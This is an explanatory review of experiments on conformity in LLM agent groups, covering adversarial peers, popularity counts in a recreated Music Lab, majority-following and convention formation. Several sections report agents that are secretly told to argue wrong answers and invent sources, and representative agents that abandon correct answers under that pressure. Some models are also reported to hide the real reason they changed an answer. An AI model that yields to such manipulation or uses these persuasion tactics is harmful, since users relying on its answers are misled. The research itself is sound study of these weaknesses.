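Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested several signals in one set-up. A representative agent reads the opinions of five peers, each with a one-sentence reason, and gives a final answer on behalf of a user. Some peers are adversaries secretly instructed to argue for a particular wrong option, while the others try to answer correctly. In the test that varies the number of adversaries, all six agents run on the same model.

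The table gives the representative's accuracy, in per cent, on the social-science questions of MMLU-Pro, which have ten options each.

| Adversaries among five peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma3 12B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 55.5 | 66.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 66.0 |
| 0 | 55.5 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 | 67.0 |
| 1 | 55.5 | 66.5 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 67.5 |
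| 2 | 53.5 | 65.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| 3 | 49.0 | 51.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 44.5 | 54.5 | 43.5 |
| 5 | 40.0 | 16.5 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 41.5 | 35.0 |

One or two adversaries made little difference here. Accuracy dropped once they held a majority and kept dropping as their number grew. Against five adversaries, Gemma3 12B answered correctly 0.5% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, so it was almost always following the group. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, lost less accuracy than the larger Qwen model.

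Two features of the design make these drops look more alarming than they are. Each added adversary replaces an honest peer, so the test measures the effect of shifting the balance between two groups, not of adding voices to one side. The prompt also tells the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents", without explaining its reasons, so an agent that adopts the majority's answer is arguably doing as instructed.

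A plain count of votes is therefore a good comparison. Ko and colleagues also used questions about social bias from the BBQ benchmark. Some are "clear", meaning the answer is in the text. The rest are "ambiguous", and the right answer to those is that nobody can tell. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the questions about race and ethnicity, for GPT-4o and for o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The adversaries ran on GPT-4o in both cases.

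| Adversaries | GPT-4o, ambiguous | GPT-4o, clear | o4-mini, ambiguous | o4-mini, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| 1 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 66.8 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 59.7 | 54.7 | 82.6 |
| 5 | 23.7 | 51.6 | 27.8 | 71.7 |

With three adversaries out of five, an agent that always followed the majority would always be wrong. GPT-4o was still right 79% of the time on clear questions and 88% on ambiguous ones, so it gave the majority much less weight than vote counting would. Reasoning helped o4-mini where the text contained the answer, but on ambiguous questions with three adversaries, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

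The same sensitivity improves accuracy when the peers are right. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct. Its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

These figures all follow S-shaped or at least steeply bending response curves, but agents can switch more easily in one direction than in the other. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), agents running on Gemini 1.5 Flash answered yes-or-no questions about attitudes. Half of those that had said yes switched once 63% of their peers disagreed, but it took 93% disagreement for half of those that had said no to switch. A group of such agents would drift towards "no" from a fairly even split, and an observer could mistake this for a reasoned conclusion.

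Conformity also varies widely between models. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of agents running on Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority, compared with 90% of those running on a Llama model. A lone dissenter does not always reduce conformity among AI agents, although it did in Asch's experiments. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) found that larger majorities produced more conformity, but also reported a case in which a single dissenting opinion seemed to increase it.

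### Apparent expertise

An agent can judge a peer's expertise from a label or from the quality of what the peer writes. Bellina and colleagues used labels, and their models conformed more when the wrong replies came from "scientists", "policemen" or "judges", by about 15% on average, and less when they came from "kids" or "chatbots". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) also concluded that language models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. If this holds widely, an agent that knows its peers are AI agents may resist them more than most exposure tests suggest.

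In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, labels describing a peer's background usually made a small difference. Agents changed their answer 51% of the time when the peer was labeled as having a graduate degree and 46% when the label said high-school diploma. Relevant expertise mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where agents changed 72% of their answers when the peer was from the right field and 46% when it was from another field.

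Shared group membership had a larger effect than rank. Bellina and colleagues told a model that it belonged to "Group X", an arbitrary name, and labelled the other participants as members of the same group or a different one. Averaged across this and similar tests of nationality and ethnicity, a shared identity raised conformity by up to 60%. People also conform more to their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another.

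Ko and colleagues left labels out and changed the model that wrote the adversaries' arguments. Better models apparently write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. A representative running on Qwen2.5 7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro against three adversaries running on the same model, and 22.6% against three running on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A representative running on the 14B model scored 31.3% against adversaries running on the same model, and 37.4% against adversaries running on the 7B model.

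GPT-4o, however, was a weaker adversary on these questions than Qwen2.5 14B, although it is generally the more capable model. Ko and colleagues suggest that an agent finds arguments from its own model family more persuasive. Their tests with Gemma agents are consistent with this, since Gemma3 12B was a more effective adversary against those agents than GPT-4o was. But the evidence for a family effect is thin, because Gemma3 12B was also among the most effective adversaries against Qwen agents and may just be good at defending wrong answers.

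### Length of argument

In human groups, those who talk most tend to have the most influence, which psychologists call the dominant speaker effect. Ko and colleagues tested this effect with one adversary among five peers. The honest peers kept to one sentence, while the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three, then five, then one paragraph, then three.

Accuracy fell on most tasks as the argument grew longer. The longest version lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the BBQ questions by 3 to 4 percentage points. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy barely changed on the ambiguous questions but fell about 10 points on the clear ones, where the text contained the answer. Adding a second adversary with a one-sentence argument had a larger effect, lowering the same model's accuracy on clear questions by 16 to 18 points.

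It's unclear how much of this comes from length itself. Three paragraphs hold more claims than one sentence, and the adversaries' instructions allowed them to invent sources. An agent that weighs evidence will be swayed more by a longer list of invented evidence. A fairer test of length would pad the argument with text that adds no claims, or have the honest peers write at the same length.

### Rhetorical style

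The same experimenters told three adversaries to write in one of three styles taken from Aristotle: stressing their own credibility, presenting structured logic and evidence, or appealing to emotion. They compared each style with neutral arguments from three adversaries.

Rhetoric did not make Qwen2.5 7B easier to mislead, and the model's accuracy rose slightly on some BBQ questions. Qwen2.5 14B did worse on MMLU-Pro when the adversaries stressed credibility or logic. All three styles lowered its accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions, by up to 7 points, but none affected it on clear ones. This is the opposite of what length did to the same model, which suggests that an agent's persuadability depends on the kind of pressure. The finding that larger models are more open to rhetoric is tentative because it rests on only two related models.

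A peer that sounds confident may be less persuasive. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* tested 23 models and found that stated reasons changed their answers, whereas assertions of confidence tended to arouse suspicion. According to a review by Hashemi and colleagues, however, the earlier *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models conformed more when unanimous peers used a confident tone. The two studies used different models and prompts, so newer models may have become more suspicious of confident claims, but nobody has shown this by giving both generations the same test.

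Agents' explanations of their own answers are of limited help in identifying which signals sway them. When Ko and colleagues asked a representative to explain itself, it said in one case that it had followed the majority, and in another it called an emotional argument more "compelling". Such remarks are suggestive, but in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models that had changed their answer because of inserted text usually justified the change with arguments about the task and never mentioned the text.

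### Popularity cues

A popularity cue shows how many others chose something, but not who they were or why. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) studied such cues with simulated social-media users that could like, repost or quote. The experimenters also told the agents which action other users mostly took, and the agents shifted towards whichever action was named. Agents engaged more overall when they saw popularity cues, and their engagement tended to concentrate further on the common action.

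Popularity influenced the agents' choices, but they did not reproduce the proportions in the prompt. They were not on the line P(A) = ρ from the previous section, where an agent copies others in exact proportion to what it sees.

The effect extends beyond social media. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reviews research in which language models that grade other models' answers changed their verdicts when they saw majority votes or the name of a source. Hashemi and colleagues cite similar results for product recommendations. An orchestrator that shows each reviewer the running score gives it a popularity cue, even if the designer didn't intend to.

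Recency can have a similar effect. Bellina and colleagues labelled each reply with a supposed arrival time, and models conformed up to 30% more to replies labelled "right now" than to those labelled as some minutes old.

### Peers that never change their minds

In an exposure test, the experimenter chooses the majority that the agent sees. The prompt can include five peers who all give the same wrong answer, but the test doesn't measure how often a real group would agree like this. Such agreement would be very rare among agents that err independently and less rare among copies of one model, as the Hanabi experiment showed.

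The scripted peers also never react to the tested agent's answers, and each trial starts afresh. Hashemi and colleagues distinguish their own work from most earlier work, which lacks this feedback loop.

An agent that gives way to its peers can make the next agent more likely to do the same. In Ko and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered clear questions about race correctly 79% of the time when three of its five peers were wrong. If a seventh agent could read all six answers, it would usually see three right and three wrong, and the group might well recover from that even split. In the other 21% of cases it would see four wrong answers and two right ones, and would be more likely to answer wrongly itself.

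## Do popularity counts make AI populations lock in on early favourites?

To test whether a group can build a lasting majority by itself, researchers let each choice add to what the next chooser sees and run the same group several times. The standard example is Music Lab, a website where Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. They picked some to listen to, rated each one, and could then download it.

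A fifth of the visitors entered an independent world, where they saw nothing about anyone else's choices. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds at random, where a number beside each song showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it. Each world kept its own counts, starting from zero, so differences between the worlds show how much a song's success depended on who happened to come first.

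The experimenters ran this design twice, with about 700 people in each influence world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, visitors to the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, and the ranked column strengthened both effects. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports inequality as a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all songs have equal shares to nearly 1 when one song has everything. Adding counts raised the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.35 in the grid experiment and from 0.20 to 0.51 in the column experiment. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result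 was possible.

### Did the human favourites last?

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, split each influence world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking in the independent world. The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, rose from about 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from about 0.57 to 0.66 with the ranked column. Samples of people choosing independently would have scored 0.79 and 0.75 in the later half, so the grid worlds had almost fully recovered and the ranked worlds had some way to go.

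Krumme and colleagues found a likely reason for the recovery. The counts affected which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A lucky song therefore drew more listeners, but they still judged it for themselves.

Van de Rijt also gives a condition for a bad favourite to survive. People must keep choosing it at least as often as its current share s of past choices:

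P(choose A | s) ≥ s

In his example, only 15% of people would pick A on their own, but 95% of the first group happen to pick it. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own taste and the first group's choices, 55% of it picks A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share drops to 75%, so 45% of the third group picks A, and the lead keeps shrinking. This is the straight-line response curve with floors, which never produces lasting lock-in.

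Van de Rijt followed such recoveries to their end by having 5,068 people choose between the options in seven pairs, such as wallpapers or environmental ideas. He gave the less appealing option in each pair a false head start of about 93% of the votes. The more appealing option still ended up with the majority in all seven pairs. In another condition, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, so unpopular options often disappeared. The less appealing option then won in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt concludes that lock-in comes mainly from limits on what people can choose, and much less from an urge to follow the crowd.

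Other human evidence is less reassuring. Partway through an experiment, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, secretly inverted the songs' download counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Van de Rijt re-examined the 20 pairs of swapped songs in which the weaker song had gained the higher count, and found that its lead shrank in every pair. The two findings are compatible, because a song can be more popular than its quality warrants even while its lead is shrinking.

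A crowd may also be unable to recover from an early mistake on some hard questions. EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* describes an experiment by Frey and van de Rijt in which people answered the same question one after another. Early mistakes disappeared on an easy question, but on a difficult one the wrong majority remained after 100 people. When Krumme and colleagues ran a model fitted to the ranked Music Lab worlds for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, the worlds still differed from one another about 70% as much as they had at 2,500.

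### The same experiment with 168,480 agents

Hashemi and colleagues recreated the Music Lab experiment with language models. They used a music generator to write 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them in training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

Each agent first read all 48 titles and chose exactly four. It then read the lyrics of those four songs, about 150 words each, and said whether it would recommend each one to others. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. In the influence worlds, agents saw the current counts at both stages, so popularity could make an agent more likely to choose a song and then more likely to recommend it.

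The experimenters did this with 13 models and created 17 worlds for each:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, with no counts and the titles in random order;
- eight worlds of 720 agents with plain counts, where the titles were still in random order;
- eight worlds of 720 agents with ranked lists, where the most recommended titles came first and the prompt mentioned this ordering.

That makes 12,960 agents per model. All the agents in a world ran on the same model, and they exchanged no messages.

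### How to measure divergence and unpredictability

Both main measures use market shares. A song's share p in a world is the number of recommendations it received there divided by the total number of recommendations in that world.

Divergence measures how far a world moved from the independent baseline. Hashemi and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

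D = Σ p(i) · ln[ p(i) / p_ind(i) ]

The sum runs over all songs, where p(i) is song i's share in the influence world and p_ind(i) is its share in the independent world. They first add half a recommendation to every song's count, because the formula fails if an independent share is zero. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

Unpredictability measures how far parallel worlds moved from each other:

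U = the average of |p_j(i) − p_k(i)| over all songs i and all pairs of worlds j and k

Suppose there are only two songs, with these shares:

| | Song A | Song B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| World 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.23 |
| World 2 | 20% | 80% | 0.33 |

For World 1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Each song's share differs by 70 percentage points between the two influence worlds, so the unpredictability is 0.7.

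If World 2 had also come out at 90 to 10, both worlds would still have a divergence of 0.23, but the unpredictability would be zero. The agents would have exaggerated a preference they already had, in the same way each time. The group has followed early accidents only when both measures are high.

With 48 songs, unpredictability can't exceed 2/48, or about 0.042, so the published values look tiny. Multiplying them by 24 gives something easier to picture, which is the percentage of recommendations that would have to move to a different song to make two typical worlds identical. (In the two-song example the multiplier is 1, so the answer is 70%.)

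### How much the models herded

Every model diverged from its baseline with both plain counts and ranked lists. The average divergence was about nine times the human level with plain counts and four times with ranked lists. The second multiple is smaller because ranking increased herding much more in people than in the models. It raised the models' average divergence by about 65%, while the human figure must have risen to between three and four times its plain-count level.

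The models differed widely. With ranked lists, OpenAI's GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much.

Unpredictability also rose. If a model's independent world is split into two groups of 720, about 7% of the recommendations would have to move for the groups to match. Between two worlds with ranked lists, this share was about 70% for models that answer without reasoning first and about 37% for reasoning models. For people it was about 30%, using the value Krumme and colleagues report for Music Lab. With plain counts, all 13 models were less predictable than people, but with ranked lists, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable.

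The ninefold figure probably exaggerates the gap between models and people. The models' choices were already concentrated before they saw any counts, with an average Gini of 0.446 in the independent worlds against 0.187 for people. Divergence gives heavy weight to songs that become popular despite rarely being picked independently. A song that climbs to half of all recommendations adds 1.15 to the sum if its independent share was 5%, and 1.96 if it was 1%. A population with many rarely picked songs can therefore score higher even if its agents follow the counts no more closely.

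Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the models that don't reason were a little over twice as bad as people. Herding among reasoning models looks even milder when measured by the rise in inequality. Their Gini coefficient rose by 0.13 with plain counts and 0.19 with ranked lists, less than the human increases of 0.15 and 0.31. For the models that don't reason, it rose by 0.34 and 0.44.

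### What ranking adds to a plain count

Ranking the list increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, and unpredictability in every model except Gemini 3 Flash.

For people, who have to scroll through the list, much of this effect may come from where they look. Krumme and colleagues found that visitors to the independent world clicked more on songs near the top of the column, even though its order was random. Most of the language models, which can read the whole list without scrolling, chose titles about equally often from all 48 positions in their independent worlds. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred titles near the top.

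Hashemi and colleagues infer that the human results with ranked lists are partly position bias, so the true gap between models and people may be wider than measured. The inference depends on an agent treating positions the same way whether or not it sees counts, but seeing counts might make it favour the top of the list. They propose a test that puts the least popular songs first. An agent that prefers early positions would choose unpopular songs, while one that follows popularity would choose from the bottom of the list. Position can't explain the results with plain counts, because each agent saw the titles in its own random order.

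*The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2015) simulated Music Lab visitors who could see download counts, and compared two ways of ordering the songs. One list put the most downloaded songs first. The other used running estimates of each song's quality to find the order that would produce the most downloads. The quality-based order led to more downloads and identified the strongest songs more reliably. It also worked better with visible counts than without them, because the counts then drew more listeners to good songs. If AI agents respond similarly, a designer could reduce lock-in by changing the sort order and keeping the counts, but the simulation only modelled people.

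### What the first thirty agents decided

Hashemi and colleagues also compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each influence world with those of the 690 who followed. The table first gives the correlation between songs' shares in the influence and independent worlds, then the correlation between songs' shares among the first 30 agents and among the later agents.

| Population | Plain counts: independent world | Plain counts: first 30 | Ranked list: independent world | Ranked list: first 30 |
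|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | >0.99 |

The first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the independent world did, even though the independent world pooled the tastes of 1,440 agents. This was true of 12 of the 13 models with plain counts (all except GPT-5) and of all 13 with ranked lists. It is stronger evidence of herding than a high correlation with the first 30 agents, which isn't proof on its own. Copies of one model have similar tastes, so the first 30 would predict the rest fairly well even if no agent saw any counts.

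For Gemma 3 4B with ranked lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the final shares almost perfectly, and the model's own preferences predicted very little. This population behaves much like the running total without floors described earlier, in which early choices set a random share that persists. For GPT-5, early choices and the model's own preferences had such similar correlations with the final shares that early luck can't have mattered much.

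Among people, the first 30 were the better predictor only with the ranked column.

### Does reasoning protect a population?

Models that reason before answering herded less. With ranked lists, the average divergence of the eight other models was 3.2 times as large as that of the five reasoning models, and with plain counts it was 2.4 times as large.

More capable models also herded less. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, which ranged from 1 to 48. The rank correlation between a model's score and its divergence was −0.85 with ranked lists and −0.55 with plain counts, though the second figure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation between score and unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline was about −0.7 in both conditions.

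The effects of reasoning and capability are hard to separate with 13 models, because the reasoning models averaged 32 on the index and the others 11. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-R1 both reason and both score 19, but of the two, only DeepSeek-R1 diverged less with ranked lists than every model that doesn't reason. So neither reasoning nor a benchmark score is enough to predict how much a population will herd. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner test.

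Models that reason can still take popularity into account. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning referred to the songs' popularity in every log. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible to social influence on simple tasks like this one, but warn that susceptibility could increase on harder tasks or when agents can argue with and reward one another.

### Did the AI populations correct themselves?

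Hashemi and colleagues applied van de Rijt's half-by-half test to the models. Nearly all the human worlds had moved towards the independent ranking. Some AI worlds moved towards it and others moved away, and the average change with ranked lists was close to zero.

One possible reason is that the agents saw the counts again in the second stage of the task, beside the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues describe songs with an early lead as more likely to be chosen and then to be assessed more favourably. In Music Lab, the counts didn't influence whether people downloaded a song they had heard, so each listener could slightly correct them. If the counts did influence the agents' assessments, the five-hundredth agent's recommendation carries less new information about the song than the five-hundredth visitor's download did.

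The lack of reliable self-correction doesn't prove permanent lock-in. A population that already follows its own preferences closely, as GPT-5's did, has little room to improve. Recovery can also be very slow when agents see a running total. Under the straight-line response curve, if agents ignored the counts a fifth of the time, an average gap would shrink by only 13% between the 360th agent and the 720th. Hashemi and colleagues therefore say only that correction was unreliable over the run they observed, and that it might appear in longer runs. However, most of the Music Lab worlds, which were about the same size, did recover within that span.

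Measuring the agents' response curves in this task would help answer the question, because it would show whether they meet van de Rijt's condition for lock-in.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Hashemi and colleagues call the human results a qualitative benchmark, because the two experiments differ in several ways that could affect herding.

The agents had to pick their four songs from titles alone before reading the lyrics. An agent with little basis for choosing between "Golden Streams" and "Velvet Web" has good reason to use any other information on the page. Visitors to Music Lab had little more information when choosing, since they saw only the names of songs and bands, but they then listened to the music, which may have separated good songs from bad ones more sharply than lyrics do.

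The agents also recommended songs to others, whereas visitors downloaded them for themselves. A song's popularity is only weak evidence of whether a particular person will like it, but it is more relevant to judging what other people would like, so it is sensible for the agents to give earlier recommendations some weight. A human experiment with the same lyrics, titles and instructions would show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

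The number of songs also differed. The agents had to choose four because visitors sampled 3.8 songs on average in the first experiment and 3.6 in the second. But visitors varied widely, and the median visitor listened to only one.

The experimenters therefore repeated the independent and ranked conditions with a limit of 12 songs instead of four. Divergence fell in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Unpredictability fell less, from about 57% of recommendations to about 48%. But the independent groups became more alike, so unpredictability rose from 8.6 to 13 times its baseline. Letting agents look at more options kept them closer to their own preferences, but it didn't make the outcome much less dependent on early luck. In a separate check, the models that don't reason herded slightly more when the experimenters reduced the randomness in their word choice.

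All the agents in a world were also copies of one model. Their personas gave them different ages and tastes, but they shared whatever tendency that model has to follow popularity counts. Nobody has yet run this experiment with a mixed population, where models less prone to follow the counts might slow the growth of a lead that the others would amplify.

Finally, the agents weren't rewarded for accuracy, and the task had no right answer. The independent ranking reflects only a model's preferences, so a population that drifts away from it hasn't made a mistake in the way a group that chooses a faulty library has. The songs may have been so close in appeal that agents lost little by following the crowd. Van de Rijt deliberately chose pairs that were hard to decide between, yet people still recovered from a false lead of 93%. The song experiment shows that early choices can determine which songs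 become popular in AI populations, but not how much better an option has to be before agents pick it despite the counts.

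## Do AI agents converge when no option is better, and how does group size matter?

The songs differed at least slightly in appeal, so shared taste could explain some of any agreement about them. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed taste as a factor by having agents choose between two meaningless letters, k and z. Science Advances published the work in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

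### Fifty agents and two letters

At the start, half the agents support each letter. On each turn, the experimenters pick one agent at random and show it a list of all the others, under random names, with the letter each one currently supports. In the prompt, they call the others "friends" and ask the agent which letter it wants to support, without offering a reward or mentioning agreement. The agent has no memory of earlier turns and doesn't see its own current letter. A run ends when the group is unanimous or when each agent has had ten turns on average.

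A model might prefer one letter, so the experimenters swapped the letters at random between turns and kept track of which option each one stood for. An agent that always says "k" therefore supports each option half the time. Agents choosing independently would split evenly, so a large and lasting majority must come from herding.

Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs per model, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups running on Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards unanimity but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

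Nine of the ten models followed the S-shaped tanh curve described earlier, each with its own value of β, the parameter De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, leaned slightly against small majorities.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models, didn't join the majority, even though it could identify one about as well as GPT-4 Turbo. In a separate test, the models had to name the more frequent of two letters in sequences of up to 501 letters, with the two fairly evenly balanced. On the longest sequences, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%.

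The list was the only information an agent had, so it's not surprising that capable models used it. Two of the five prompt wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different response curve, and one changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a lesser extent. With the labels "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they didn't reliably join even a unanimous group, presumably because they kept answering "yes" when the group's option was labeled "no".

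### The size at which unanimity fails

Unanimity is harder to reach in a large group because somebody is usually out of step. When nearly everyone agrees, an agent still picks the other letter with probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about N·e^(−2β) strays at any moment, and it becomes unanimous quickly only if that number is below about one. The condition is

β > ½ ln N

At β = 2, an agent goes against the majority about 1.8% of the time, or on average about one agent in a group of 50 and nine in a group of 500. Below the threshold, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with group size.

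For most models, β also fell as the group grew. The next table gives the group size at which each model's β crossed the threshold, and the value of β that the formula implies at that size.

| Model | Largest group that reaches consensus readily | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000, the largest size tested | above 3.5 |

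Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo already failed to follow the majority in groups of 20.

These limits apply to unanimity, and a group can herd heavily without being unanimous. At β = 1.7, a group of Llama agents would stay around 96% on one side. The majority disappears only when β falls below 1, as happened with some models in larger groups.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, had larger limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 stable relationships, and note that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceed it. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents only read lists of choices. De Marzo told the site that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", but not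 that agents can work together on complex tasks.

All ten models date from June 2024 or earlier, so β may not fall in newer ones. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured the response curves of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, all from 2025, in groups of 20 to 500. β stayed level or rose slightly as the groups grew. If that continues in larger groups, size will do little to prevent consensus, because the threshold rises slowly, from 3.1 for 500 agents to 4.6 for 10,000. But they tested only three pairs of options, which were opinions instead of letters.

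### The naming game

In a large system, an agent may never see what everyone else has chosen. The naming game is a standard model of how a convention can spread through such a group. Two randomly drawn agents each name an option from a fixed pool without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees the other's choice, and it remembers both choices and the points from its last five encounters.

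Following others is sensible here because agents are rewarded for matching. But the reward depends only on matching one partner at a time, and the prompt doesn't mention a wider group.

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran the game with groups of 24 agents and a pool of ten letters. The agents ran on one of three Llama models or on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, groups settled on a single letter. All except those running on Llama 2 70B, the oldest model, did so within 15 rounds, or about 30 encounters per agent (a round has as many encounters as there are agents). Groups of 200 took a similar number of rounds.

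A version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, shows how a convention spreads. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B repeated their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. If one letter happens to be slightly more common, its users match more often, so they tend to keep it while others switch to it.

### A preference that appears after a few encounters

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, and these letters differed between models. If the ten letters were equally good, each should have become the convention in about a tenth of the groups. The imbalance appeared even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B, whose agents showed no detectable preference in their first choices.

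Ashery and colleagues traced the source in Llama 3.1 70B, with Q and M as the options. In their first encounter, agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference, even over 10,000 trials. They picked it 48.7% of the time in the second encounter and 56.3% in the third.

By the third encounter, many agents had a mixed history, and they didn't treat the two letters alike. Agents that had played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M, chose M 85% of the time. Agents that had played Q and seen M, then played M and seen Q, chose Q 45% of the time. The two rates would be equal if the agents had no preference between the letters.

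So the agents were neutral only when their memory was empty. Otherwise, their preference depended on what they had already seen, and situations that triggered it came up repeatedly in the game.

This is a problem for any independent baseline taken in a fresh session. An agent's first answer may not reliably predict what it does after an hour of work, even without peer influence. A more careful baseline would give the agent invented histories, swap the labels in them, and check whether its answers change to match.

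### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Once a group had settled on a letter, it usually kept using that letter. Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always named the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that would make all the other agents switch.

When a group needed committed agents to make it switch letters, the share required ranged from 2% to 67% of the group. The lowest figure, equal to one agent in a group of 48, came from Llama 3 70B when the group had settled on the letter its agents were less inclined to adopt. The highest came from Llama 2 70B. In each model, the letter that usually won from a fresh start was also harder to dislodge. Llama 3.1 70B groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

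For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite a similar experiment with people in which the threshold was about 25%.

The percentages depend on the set-up. For most of the models, the experimenters counted a convention as overturned only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed with more time. The agents also remembered only five encounters in most groups and three in the groups running on Llama 3 70B, so an agent that meets two committed agents in a row may have few other encounters to draw on. Longer memories would probably make a convention harder to overturn.

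### From two agents to ten thousand

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) replaced the letters with words and varied group size. It tested four models (GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B) with eleven word pairs on which language models are known to show bias, such as "man" and "woman".

Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive. But with two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 states. The experimenters recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in each state, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with live models.

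In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It amplified some. Agents running on Llama or GPT-4o leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" at the start, and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
- It created others. The same models began with no preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
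- It reversed others. Agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", and most groups that reached consensus settled on "gay".

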